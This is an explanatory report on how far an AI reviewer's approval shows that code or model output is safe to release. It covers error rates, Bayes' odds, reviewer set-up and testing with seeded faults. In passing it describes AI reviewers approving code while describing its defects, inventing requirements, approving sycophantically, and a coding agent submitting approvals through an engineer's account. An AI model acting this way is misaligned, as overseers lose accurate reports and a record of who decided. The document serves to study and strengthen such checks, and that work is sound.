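# When approval by an AI reviewer is meaningful evidence that work is safe to release

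## What an AI approval is and how to weigh it

An AI reviewer is a language model, alone or with tools, that judges whether a piece of work is acceptable. Organisations increasingly use its verdict as a gate that work must pass before release. Some no longer involve a person between the verdict and the release.

In software, programmers submit a code change as a pull request, a proposal that someone reviews before it merges into the main code. At Intercom, which makes customer-service software, Anthropic's model Claude writes some of these changes and a second AI system reviews them. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a system in which one agent checks that the description states the problem properly, another checks that the change does what the description says, and others check safety and logic. If the system approves, the change merges, and merged code at Intercom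 reaches production in twelve minutes on average. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, 497 changes went out this way without a human reviewer.

AI reviewers also check documents and the output of models. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, uses them to review technical specifications and incident reports. Model output ranges from an answer to a customer to a task that an agent has carried out. Researchers call the use of a language model to grade or accept such output LLM-as-a-judge, and the practice now extends to judging whole models. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge's verdicts to test whether a model fails rarely enough to be certified as safe. In each case, a person or a model produced the work, and the reviewer's approval is evidence that the work is sound. The strength of that evidence depends on numbers that the approval doesn't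 show.

### The forms an approval takes

The simplest form of AI approval is an explicit verdict. In September 2026 GitHub, a platform on which teams store and review code, let its Copilot reviewer approve pull requests. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), every review includes an "approval assessment", which does not count towards the merge requirements. Copilot can also give an approval that does count, but only if an administrator switches this on. New commits cancel the approval because the reviewer judged an earlier version.

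Even an explicit verdict can leave no record of who decided or what conditions they set. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) reviewed the merges at a London fintech startup where he is technical lead. Of 263 merges in October, 71 had only an approval that a coding agent had submitted through his account. GitHub showed each one as an ordinary approval by Manji, and he could not establish afterwards whether he or the agent had decided. An engineer approved two other changes on condition that a fix came first, but GitHub counted both as full approvals, and both merged without the fix.

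Other systems approve work when a score reaches a threshold. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer that accepts a change only if confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and every part of the change falls into a safe category, such as formatting or removing dead code. A higher threshold should let fewer faults through but reject more sound work, so it is hard to judge what such an approval is worth without knowing the threshold.

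Several reviewers may also vote, and the result then depends a good deal on how the votes are counted. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had fourteen models judge feedback on students' programs. A simple majority caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback, while a rule that let any four judges veto caught 30.9%. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) sets out a rule for up to seven specialised reviewers and a coordinating model. The rule still approves an otherwise clean change that has a single warning, and Cloudflare openly acknowledges this bias towards approval.

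The weakest form of AI approval is the absence of comments. Anthropic's code review tool posts the bugs it finds but doesn't approve changes. According to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, it reports findings on 84% of pull requests over 1,000 lines but only 31% of those under 50, so most small changes get no comments. People tend to accept a machine's verdict without enough checking of their own (automation bias), and a hurried colleague may take the lack of comments for clearance even though the tool has given no verdict. A lack of comments can also mean that the review failed. Nearly 10% of the judgments that Jain and colleagues collected had no usable label.

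An approval covers only the question the reviewer was asked. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, from the web-hosting company Vercel, describes a system in which a model sorts pull requests into high and low risk and an agent approves the low-risk ones. A low-risk label means that the change touches nothing dangerous, such as payments or authentication, but not that the change works.

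### Faults and the two ways to be wrong

A fault is a defect serious enough to make release a mistake. Work that has one is faulty, and all other work is sound, even if it looks clumsy. Telling the two apart takes care. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches to Django, a Python web framework. All 90 passed the usual tests of a public benchmark, but 60 failed a stricter set. After rechecking, the researchers relabeled eleven patches, leaving 55 wrong and 35 correct. For 32 of the 55, the strict test may still require more than the original request did.

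With faults defined, three quantities describe any gate:

- The base rate is the share of submitted work that has a fault before any review.
- The false approval rate is the share of all faulty items that the reviewer approves.
- The false rejection rate is the share of all sound items that the reviewer rejects.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Work is faulty | False approval | Correct rejection |
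| Work is sound | Correct approval | False rejection |

Both error rates are calculated along a row of this table. Someone deciding on a release needs to know the share of approved work that is faulty, which is calculated down the approval column. The two kinds of figure are easy to confuse, and the share of faulty work among approvals can be unacceptable even when the reviewer's false approval rate is respectable.

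Papers define these rates differently because they disagree about what counts as "positive". Jain and colleagues treat valid work as positive, so a false approval is a false positive. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses the same convention, and its false-positive rate is the share of incorrect answers that the verifier accepts. For Feng and colleagues, a positive is a failure that the judge flags, so a false approval is a false negative. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of judges that look for human rights violations in models' responses, also uses this convention. Shen and colleagues avoid the problem by using the terms "false success" and "false alarm". Jain and colleagues report true positive rates above 96% for most of their judges. A reader used to the other convention would take this to mean that those judges catch nearly all faults, when they typically caught fewer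 than a quarter of the invalid items.

One also cannot predict whether a reviewer will more often approve bad work or reject good work. In *UDHRBench*, three of the four judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses. *VerifierBench* (2026) found the reverse in checks that models wrote for the work of AI agents. Depending on the model, these checks rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones.

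### From error rates to the odds that work is sound

Suppose authors submit 1,000 changes and 100 of them are faulty, a base rate of 10%. The reviewer approves 90% of the sound changes and 20% of the faulty ones, which comes to 810 sound changes and 20 faulty ones. Of the 830 approved changes, 2.4% are faulty, compared with 10% of those submitted.

The general rule is simplest in odds, the number of sound items for each faulty one. Before review the odds are 900 to 100, or 9 to 1. Approval keeps 90% of the sound items and 20% of the faulty ones, so the odds become 9 × 0.9 to 1 × 0.2, which is 40.5 to 1. Review has multiplied them by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. This factor is the likelihood ratio: how many times likelier an approval is for sound work than for faulty work. Write b for the base rate, f for the false approval rate and r for the false rejection rate, and the calculation is

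odds after approval = prior odds × likelihood ratio = (1 − b)/b × (1 − r)/f

This is Bayes' rule. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves it for AI verifiers and describes the two extremes. Approval is conclusive if the reviewer never approves faulty work, which makes the ratio infinite, and it doesn't change the odds if the ratio is 1.

| Base rate | Sound work approved | Faulty work approved | Likelihood ratio | Approvals per 1,000 | Faulty among the approved |
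|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 830 | 20 (2.4%) |
| 10% | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 870 | 60 (6.9%) |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 1 | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| 30% | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 690 | 60 (8.7%) |

If a reviewer approves 90% of safe changes and 90% of unsafe ones, its approval carries no information about whether a change is safe. The reviewer can still appear to work, because it rejects 100 of every 1,000 changes, presumably with comments attached.

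The value of an approval depends largely on the reviewer's false approval rate, and much less on its false rejection rate. For the reviewer with 20% false approvals, halving that rate cuts the share of faults among approved changes from 2.4% to 1.2%. Tripling its false rejection rate from 10% to 30% raises the share only from 2.4% to 3.1%, though the extra rejections waste time and try people's patience.

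Anyone setting up a release gate can also use the rule to work out how accurate the reviewer must be. If at most 1% of released changes may be faulty, the odds that an approved change is sound must be at least 99 to 1. If 10% of changes are faulty before review, reaching those odds takes a likelihood ratio of 11, so a reviewer that approves 90% of sound changes can approve only about 8% of faulty ones. If 30% are faulty before review, it can approve only about 2% of them.

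Reviewers that have been tested can fall far short of that. Shen and colleagues ran each of their three models at low, medium and high effort, which controls how much work the model does before it answers. Across the nine combinations, the reviewers approved wrong patches in 290 of 495 reviews and correct ones in 288 of 315, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. By the researchers' count, 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the usual tests are wrong. Among patches approved by this pool of reviewers, that share would fall to about 11%. The doubtful labels may make the models look worse than they are, but on these labels even the best setting approved 45% of the wrong patches.

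Such rates may not carry over from one batch of work to another. Aksu's proof assumes that, once we know whether a piece of work is sound, the reviewer's errors are independent of the author's. The arithmetic doesn't need this assumption if f is the rate on this author's own faults. It does need it when we use a rate from one batch of work for another, as nearly everyone who quotes a published figure does.

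### What follows for a release decision

Overall accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, does not show whether approved work is safe to release. Only about 7.5% of the items in Jain and colleagues' data were invalid, so a judge that approved everything would be right about 92.5% of the time. A judge that recognised 96% of the valid items and 25% of the invalid ones would be less accurate, at about 91%, even though it would catch some invalid work.

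A more accurate judge can give less reliable approvals. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 items, 83 of which are violations. The first judge is 90% accurate and misses 36 violations, while the second is 85% accurate and misses 20. Of the items each judge approves, 4.1% are violations for the first and 2.5% for the second. Agreement rates can mislead in the same way, because two raters who approve nearly everything will nearly always agree.

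Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items and the share of sound items that a judge classifies correctly. This suits their purpose of comparing how often different models misbehave, but it is less suited to deciding on a release. A reviewer that approves 90% of sound work and 20% of faulty work has a balanced accuracy of 85%. One that approves 70% of sound work and 1% of faulty work has 84.5%. Yet on the 1,000 changes, the first reviewer approves 20 faulty ones and the second approves one.

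The share of work that a reviewer approves is no substitute either. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that this share overstates quality when most work is bad and understates it when most is good. The reviewer in the first row of the table above approves 83% of changes when 90% are sound, and would approve 41% if only 30% were sound.

The same approval also leaves a different risk of faults for different authors, because their base rates differ. With the same reviewer, an author whose changes are faulty 30% of the time still has 8.7% faulty after approval, against 2.4% for an author at 10%. The first author's work after review is only slightly better than the second author's before it. Gaps of this kind may well exist inside a single company. Intercom reports a revert rate, the share of changes undone after merging, of 5.39% for backend code written by people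 and 0.53% for backend code written by AI. Revert rates leave out faults that review stopped and faults that nobody noticed, so they are not base rates, and people and models may well have been given different work. Even so, a tenfold gap is large enough to matter when setting one rule for everybody.

Adams and colleagues describe how Meta sets separate conditions for human authors, mechanical code transformations and AI-generated changes. An AI source of changes must go 60 days without a production incident and with few reverts before its work may merge automatically. In effect, this admits only authors with a low base rate of bad changes. The reviewer's error rates can also depend on the author. When Jain and colleagues correct for their judges' leniency, they assume that each judge has the same error rates for every model it judges, which they call a strong assumption.

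An average false approval rate is least informative about rare faults that do great damage, because every fault counts equally toward it. Suppose that of the 100 faulty changes, 99 would each take one day to repair, and one would destroy customer data and take 500 days to put right. A reviewer catches 80 of the ordinary faults but misses the disaster. Its false approval rate is 20%, the same as in the first example, but it has prevented only 13% of the damage, measured in repair days. Testing the reviewer on 100 typical faults would hardly reveal the problem, since such a sample contains only about one disaster.

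The average also doesn't show how misses are spread across faults. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the false approval rate as a property of the item under review, so that some errors almost always get past a given reviewer and others almost never do. If a 20% rate means that every fault has a one-in-five chance of slipping through on each run, a second run of the same reviewer would leave about 4 of the 100 faults. But if the reviewer always misses the same 20 faults and catches the other 80, all 20 will remain however many times it runs, and it gives no protection against a serious fault among them.

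### Four conditions

The likelihood ratio applies to a particular approval only if the rates behind it hold for the work being reviewed, which depends on four conditions.

An AI reviewer's approval is evidence that a fault is absent only if the reviewer could have seen that fault. Zietsman (2026) gave Claude a short function, with no specification, that estimated interest rates by a method contrary to bond-market convention. In all five runs, Claude raised a different concern and declared the code correct. Nothing in the code pointed to the convention, so the false approval rate for this fault was 100%, whatever Claude's average rate may be.

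An AI reviewer's approval is stronger evidence when someone has measured how often the reviewer misses defects in similar work. One way to do this is to plant known defects, called seeded faults, in the work it reviews and count how many get past it. Counting its rejections is not enough, because they show only what it caught.

An AI reviewer's approval is stronger evidence when the reviewer and the author tend to make different errors. Two models have correlated errors when they go wrong on the same items more often than expected by chance. A reviewer whose errors correlate with the author's tends to miss the faults that the author tends to make, so a catch rate measured on other authors' faults will overstate how well it catches this author's.

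A meaningful approval does not depend on the author's wishes. An approval is sycophantic when the author's claims, confidence or insistence, rather than the work itself, led to it. A reviewer that yields in this way would have approved the work whether or not it had a fault, so its approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.

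## What the reviewer needs to see and do

Whether a reviewer can see a fault depends on what it receives and what it can do. Suppose an online shop gives refunds within 7 days of purchase and wants to change this to within 14 days of delivery. Its code compares the age of `order.date` with a limit, and the author submits a change that raises the limit from 7 to 14. But `order.date` holds the date of purchase, so the new code will wrongly refuse a refund to a customer who ordered 20 days ago and received the parcel 10 days ago.

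A reviewer that sees only this line cannot find the fault. It needs the shop's new rule to know that the delivery date matters, and the rest of the code to learn what `order.date` contains. It could then confirm the fault by running the code on such an order. Whether it mentions the fault depends on its instructions.

### A requirement to compare the work with

In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman argues that AI review without an outside requirement is circular. A model that writes code from a vague request fills the gaps with guesses. The reviewer receives the code but no record of what the requester wanted, so it can judge only whether the code is consistent and looks sensible, and a wrong guess that looks sensible passes. Using another company's model as the reviewer may remove some shared blind spots, but that model has no record of what the requester wanted either.

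As a remedy, Zietsman proposes an executable specification, a set of concrete examples that a program can run. One example might state that with 10 items and 5 to a page, the second page holds items 6 to 10. AI review would then cover what such examples cannot easily express, such as a change that drifts from the system's intended design.

The paper's experiments cover much less than its argument does. Zietsman ran three small experiments, each using five short Python functions with one planted bug per function. AI reviewers examined each function five times without a specification, and Zietsman also ran prewritten examples against the same functions. The first set had textbook bugs, such as a mishandled leap year, and Claude found every one in every run. Reviewers seem able to find bugs like these from general programming knowledge, without a stated requirement.

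The code in the other two sets was wrong only under a professional convention, and results varied widely. Claude caught the bugs in 19 of 25 runs in the second experiment. In the third, four models caught them in 57 of 100 runs. None of the four noticed a violation of a medical coding rule about which codes can be a principal diagnosis. A function for aircraft fuel reserves had the values for jet and piston aircraft swapped, and in all five runs Claude asserted that the swapped values were the real rule.

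The prewritten examples caught all fifteen bugs, but whoever wrote them knew where the bugs were. Zietsman also never compares the same reviewer with and without the specification. The first version of the second experiment came closest, by accident, because comments in the code stated the conventions and the reviewer checked the code against them until Zietsman removed the comments. So the experiments show that reviewers can miss violations of rules they don't know, but not how much a written requirement would help.

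The argument is most convincing for rules that exist only inside one organisation, like the shop's switch from purchase to delivery, which no model could have learned in training. A requirement can also be wrong. If the law gave customers 30 days, a reviewer could correctly confirm that the code follows the shop's rule, and the shop would still release a fault.

### The material around the change

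Many AI reviewers receive only the diff, the list of lines that a change adds and removes. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested how much they find this way, using 350 pull requests and the comments that human reviewers made on them. Kumar classified the issues in about two thirds of the pull requests as visible in the changed lines. Another 21% required understanding other code in the same file, and 12% involved other files.

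Kumar ran eight models on a sample of 100 pull requests. With only the diff and a short summary, they found 15% to 31% of the issues that people had raised, according to the abstract, though the model-by-model results range from 21% to 31%. These figures don't translate directly into a false approval rate, because people comment on many things that are not faults. Kumar also told each model to report about four to six issues per pull request, which limited how many it could find on heavily discussed ones.

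All eight models did worse when Kumar added surrounding code and test outlines to the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall score, which combines issues found with penalties for invented ones, fell from 0.190 to 0.122. On issues that depended on surrounding code, where the extra material should have helped most, its score fell from 0.22 to 0.10 as soon as Kumar added that code. Kumar concludes that reviewers should get only the diff.

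OpenAI reached nearly the opposite conclusion about its own code reviewer. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and the ability to run code. It caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Because the team added both capabilities together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Training the model specifically for review improved the results further.

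The two findings can be reconciled because the reviewers had different access to the code. Kumar's models received one fixed prompt of at most 2,500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and could not look anything up. The program that built the prompts also dropped any file that didn't fit, so a model may not have seen all of a large change. OpenAI's reviewer could search for what it needed. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) describes the same approach in OpenCodeReview, a system whose agents search the repository for evidence in other files. In the refund example, a reviewer that can search will look up where the code sets `order.date`, which may well be in a file that a fixed bundle of nearby code leaves out.

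Reviewers with this kind of access now find most known bugs in public code. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a copy of each repository as it stood when a known bug was introduced. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in one of its top five comments in 71.9% of cases. Repository access can't account for the whole gap between this and Kumar's 31%, because these models are newer and this benchmark counts only confirmed bugs.

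Performance dropped by as much as 25.5% on a large company's private code. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to bugs that a reader cannot infer from the diff and can confirm only with more knowledge of the project. Some of that knowledge may not be in the repository, so it makes sense to write it down for the reviewer.

### Running the work

A reviewer can predict what code will do by reading it, and can test that prediction by running it. If the reviewer suspects a bug in the refund code, it can create an order with a purchase date 20 days ago and a delivery date 10 days ago, then check whether the shop issues a refund.

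A reviewer that can run code may rarely do so. In Yang and colleagues' study, agents spent most of their steps reading and searching. Claude Opus 5 ran code in 9.7% of its steps and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%. Some agents also relied on misleading descriptions or comments that they could have tested. An organisation that wants its reviewer to base approvals on running code should require it to return the commands it ran and their output.

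Instructions can make a reviewer more thorough at little extra cost. In the same study, prompts that encouraged exploration improved bug detection by up to 5.8% and made reviews 10% more expensive. Using several agents improved detection by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much.

### What the reviewer has to report

A reviewer may detect a problem and leave it out of its report. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately tuned OpenAI's reviewer to avoid false alarms and accepted that it would find somewhat fewer bugs. Their reason is practical: people stop using a tool that bothers them too often. They want the reviewer to produce findings that maximise

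P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

where P(correct) is the probability that the finding is right. Write p for that probability, S for the cost saved, V for the cost of verification and F for the cost of a false alarm. A comment is worth making when pS − V − (1 − p)F is above zero, which means that p must exceed (V + F)/(S + F).

Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. If missing a fault would waste an hour, the reviewer should comment once it is 37.5% sure. The threshold rises to 75% if missing the fault would waste 20 minutes, and falls to about 5% if it would waste ten hours. This rule is sensible as long as the reviewer judges the damage correctly. A reviewer that mistakes the refund window for a minor detail would not report a fault that affects thousands of customers.

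This is why silence from such a reviewer is weaker evidence than an explicit approval. For example, if 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty, the reviewer might suspect a problem in 80 of the faulty changes and 180 of the sound ones, but be confident enough to comment on only 60 of the faulty changes and 45 of the sound ones.

| Outcome | Sound changes | Faulty changes | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
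| No suspicion | 720 | 20 | 2.7% |
| Suspicion, but no comment | 135 | 20 | 12.9% |
| All changes without a comment | 855 | 40 | 4.5% |

Approval has a likelihood ratio of 4 if it requires that no suspicion remains, compared with about 2.4 for silence, where the reviewer leaves no comments. Silence also hides a group of 155 changes that are more likely to be faulty than an unreviewed change. Approval loses this advantage if the system prints "approved" whenever there are no comments.

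OpenAI's reviewer comments on only 36% of the pull requests written entirely by the company's coding agent, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against taking a clean review as a guarantee. The reviewer leaves some suspicions unreported, whereas the automated checks that OpenAI uses while training models are meant to catch as many mistakes as possible. A reviewer that approves releases with no person checking after it should probably also try to catch as many as possible, since any real problem it suspects but doesn't report will be released. Users can adjust OpenAI's reviewer in this direction with written instructions.

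Asking a reviewer for more than a verdict can also make it reject good work. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution. The models saw the written requirement and the code but could not run anything. In one mode they only had to say whether the code met the requirement, and in another they also had to explain their answer. In the fullest mode they had to provide an explanation and a corrected version whenever the answer was no.

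The table gives the results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks. In each cell, the false rejection rate comes first and the false approval rate second.

| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% / 2.4% | 58.5% / 0% | 73.2% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% / 2.4% | 34.1% / 1.2% | 36.0% / 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% / 8.5% | 23.2% / 7.3% | 34.1% / 5.5% |
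| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% / 17.1% | 86.6% / 6.7% | 84.1% / 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% / 6.7% | 31.1% / 14.6% | 48.8% / 4.9% |

Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects. But on all three sets of tasks in the study, every model rejected more correct code in the fullest mode than when it gave only a verdict. On the largest set, the number of correct programs GPT-4o rejected rose from 184 to 451, while the number of buggy programs it approved fell from 19 to almost none. Its few remaining approvals were strong evidence, but a reviewer that rejects 88% of correct work is close to useless. On the same set, the likelihood ratio of Claude Sonnet 4.5's approvals rose only from 6.3 to 6.9.

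These models are from 2024 and 2025 and the tasks are short exercises, so the rates are out of date. The study is still good evidence that AI reviewers wrongly reject work as well as wrongly approve it, and that the wording of a request can greatly change the error rates. A false approval rate measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

Jin and Chen also examined the reasons given for 4,190 wrong rejections. In 48%, the model claimed that the logic was faulty, often without giving an example of an input that would fail. In another 14%, it invented a requirement. Gemini also gave 147 answers in which the explanation contradicted the verdict. In 88% of these, it approved the code while describing defects in it, so a gate that checks only the verdict would release that code.

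Running the reviewer's proposed fix exposes many of its wrong rejections. Jin and Chen ran the original program and the fix on the same tests. They overturned the rejection if both passed and behaved alike, or if only the original passed. Across the five models, this cut the average false rejection rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%, but slightly increased false approvals for most of them. The method depends heavily on the benchmark's own tests, and a team that already has tests this good needs the reviewer's opinion less.

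They also suggest making the reviewer cite the part of the requirement that the code violates and give an input that shows the failure. This should discourage invented objections, but it could also lead a reviewer to drop a correct suspicion that it can't prove. It seems safer to let the reviewer list unproved suspicions separately and to withhold approval until someone has confirmed them or ruled them out.

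### Evidence that others can check

An approval is worth more when it comes with evidence that anyone can check without trusting the reviewer. For a change in behaviour, the simplest such evidence is a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. A test that also passes on the old code gives no evidence that the change achieved anything.

Such a test can still repeat the author's misunderstanding. For the refund change, the author might test an order bought 10 days ago. The old code refuses the refund and the new code pays it, so the test fails before the change and passes after it, but the fault remains. A test using the order bought 20 days ago and delivered 10 days ago exposes the fault because the test is based on the shop's rule. It is therefore better to derive tests from the requirement, ideally before reading the author's code. Even then, a few tests cover only a few cases,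 as the Django patches in Shen and colleagues' study showed.

A machine-checked proof can show that a stated property holds in every case. The author or the reviewer writes the property and a proof in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof.

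AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The project started from fuzz tests, which run a library on huge numbers of varied inputs to check for crashes. A fuzz test covers only the inputs it runs, but the proofs show that the program will exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

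EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of these proofs. They apply to 239 particular entry points into the libraries and assume a program that does one thing at a time, a fixed amount of memory, and a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor. The libraries may still have other bugs. Claude also patched some bugs along the way, and a proof about patched code doesn't apply to the unpatched version that people may be running.

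Even within those limits, a program can run without crashing and still give wrong answers, as the faulty refund code does. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs, which break the implicit rules for how software should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

Ruling out wrong answers requires proving a property about what the program is supposed to do. In category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, one such property is that any transaction a blockchain network accepts must be able to pay its fees when it runs. That proof is about a model of the system, so someone must separately establish that the real code matches the model. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right property and assumptions. Keles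 (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but is not much reassured to hear that a system is "formally verified", because people mean many different things by it.

A proof and a reviewer can therefore complement each other. Suppose that of 1,000 changes, 30 crash, 70 give wrong answers, and the rest are sound. A gate that requires proof that a change won't crash stops the 30 but lets the 70 through. If every sound change gets its proof, 7.2% of released changes are faulty. Adding a reviewer that approves 90% of sound changes and 20% of those that give wrong answers lowers that share to 1.7%. The reviewer alone, if it also approved 20% of the changes that crash, would leave 2.4%.

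| What comes with the approval | How someone else can check it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict | They would have to repeat the review | Every fault the reviewer may have missed |
| An explanation | Compare each claim with the work | Anything the explanation leaves out |
| A test that fails before the change and passes after it | Run it on both versions | Other cases, and a wrong idea of the right result |
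| A machine-checked proof | Run the checker and read the stated property | Everything outside the property and its assumptions |

### A review request for the refund change

The following request would give an approval of the refund change a definite meaning.

1. **Requirement.** The shop refunds an order in full if the customer asks within 14 days of delivery. The date of purchase doesn't matter.
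2. **Material.** The reviewer gets the exact version that the shop would release, the whole repository with search tools, and a note of any business rules that the code doesn't contain.
3. **Runs.** The reviewer runs the existing tests on the new version. It also writes tests from the requirement and runs them on both versions, including an order bought 20 days ago and delivered 10 days ago. It returns the tests, the commands and the output.
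4. **Report.** For each part of the requirement, the reviewer names the code that meets it and the run that shows this. An objection cites the part that the code violates and an input that fails. Suspicions without such an input go in a separate list.
5. **Verdict.** The reviewer answers "approve", "reject" or "cannot tell". It may approve only if every part of the requirement has evidence and the list of suspicions is empty. The gate treats silence, an error or a missing run as no approval.
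6. **Limits.** The reviewer lists what it did not check, such as whether the payment company actually sends the money.

The author's one-line change would fail at the third item because, both before and after it, the shop refuses to refund the order delivered 10 days ago.

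## Measuring how often faulty work is approved

A careful request gives an approval a definite meaning, but the reviewer will still approve some faulty work. To find out how much, a team has to test the reviewer on work whose faults it already knows:

1. Collect real faults from the past and seeded faults, along with sound work of the same kinds.
2. Have at least two experts label each item separately, without seeing the reviewer's verdict. They record whether it is faulty, what type of fault it has and how much damage the fault would do.
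3. Run the reviewer exactly as it runs in production, with the same model, prompt, tools and program for reading its answers.
4. Count false approvals among the faulty items, for each type and severity of fault, and false rejections among the sound items, for each type of work.
5. Report each rate with the number of items behind it and a margin of error.

### What each source of faults gets wrong

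Past faults are realistic, but they include only the ones somebody noticed. Suppose a shop's code had 100 faults last year. The reviewer misses 5% of the 60 obvious ones and half of the 40 subtle ones, so its actual false approval rate is 23%. If people noticed 54 of the obvious faults and only 10 of the subtle ones, a test on those 64 would give a rate of about 12%.

A test set can also make the reviewer seem worse than it is. If the reviewer was already in use last year, it approved every fault that reached customers. A test set built only from those faults would suggest that it approves all faulty work, and one built only from faults it correctly rejected would suggest that it approves none, so the team needs to include both. The team should also restore the repository to its state before each fault was fixed, or the reviewer may find the fix there.

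With seeded faults, a team can choose how many to test and of what type, including disasters that haven't happened yet. But seeded faults may be too easy to find. People tend to plant textbook bugs, and Claude found every one of those in Zietsman's first experiment. A model that writes the faults it will later review may not think of the kinds it overlooks. A team can check for this by comparing how often the reviewer misses past and seeded faults of the same type. If it misses seeded faults much less often, they are probably too easy. If faults are planted in the live review stream, the gate must also withdraw them after the verdict, even if the reviewer approves them.

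### Labels and set-up

Labelling errors limit how low a miss rate a test can demonstrate. If 3 of 100 items labelled faulty are really sound, a perfect reviewer will approve them and appear to miss 3% of the faulty work.

Some items have no clear label. For *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three volunteers judged whether an office agent had permission to make each of 106 changes to data. On 28 changes, no clear majority said yes or no. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the benchmark's own label 72 times. Experts who know their organisation's rules should do better than volunteers, but some cases will probably still divide them. Dropping these cases makes the test easier than the real work, so it would be safer to keep them as a separate group and report how many the reviewer approves.

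A reviewer's set-up can affect its accuracy as much as the model it uses. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) compares four set-ups for a reviewer that decides whether an operation is allowed. Each was tested on the same 40 groups of four related cases. The best set-up got all four cases right in 34 groups, and the others did so in 22, 11 and none.

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) treats a judge as a whole configuration: the model, the prompt template, the grading instructions, the text generation settings, the program that reads the answer and the software that serves the model. Changing any part makes a new judge. One model tested in the paper wrapped 211 of its 612 answers in formatting marks that the reading program did not accept. A test should count such answers as the release gate would, so they are approvals if the gate lets unreadable answers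 through.

The same study shows why results should be reported by type of task. Under strict instructions, one judge chose the benchmark's preferred answer in 80% of comparisons across 485 tasks, enough to pass the study's threshold, but in only 38% of comparisons on the tasks that tested following precise instructions.

### How many faults a test needs

If a reviewer misses a share p of faults, the probability that it misses none of n independent faults is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

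p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

So catching all of 60 faults supports the claim that a reviewer misses under 5% of them, and catching all of 300 supports a claim of under 1%. The 3/n approximation is close to the exact bound. For no errors in 96, 102 and 485 trials, Usami and colleagues report exact bounds of 3.07%, 2.9% and 0.616%, while 3/n gives 3.13%, 2.94% and 0.619%.

A few misses raise the requirement quickly. These are the smallest numbers of faults that support each statement:

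| Misses in the test | "Under 10%" | "Under 5%" | "Under 1%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

In one of Usami and colleagues' tests, a judge made 2 errors in 102 trials, a rate of 2%. The upper bound on the true rate is 6%, so the result does not establish that the rate is under 5%.

In these formulas, n is the number of faults, not the number of items labeled. If 10% of a team's work is faulty, the team must label about 600 randomly sampled items to find 60 faults. The bound for each group of faults depends on the number of faults in that group. If a reviewer catches all 300 faults in a sample and only 20 of them are severe, the team can report a miss rate under 1% for faults overall but only under 14% for severe ones. Ten variants of one bug provide much less evidence than ten unrelated faults, because a reviewer that misses one variant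 will probably miss the others.

A good reviewer can fail a small test. A reviewer that misses 2% of faults has a 70% chance of missing at least one of 60, and after even one miss the team could no longer claim a miss rate under 5%. A team that expects a few misses should plan a test with more faults from the start. Adding faults after each disappointing result until the bound looks right makes the 95% confidence level meaningless.

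Experts can also check approved work directly. If they examine 300 randomly chosen approvals and find no faults, then under 1% of approved work is faulty, with 95% confidence. This limits the estimated risk of releasing approved work without requiring estimates of the base rate or the error rates. The result is valid only if the experts find the faults the reviewer missed and the mix of work stays the same.

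### Published rates for two reviewers of agent actions

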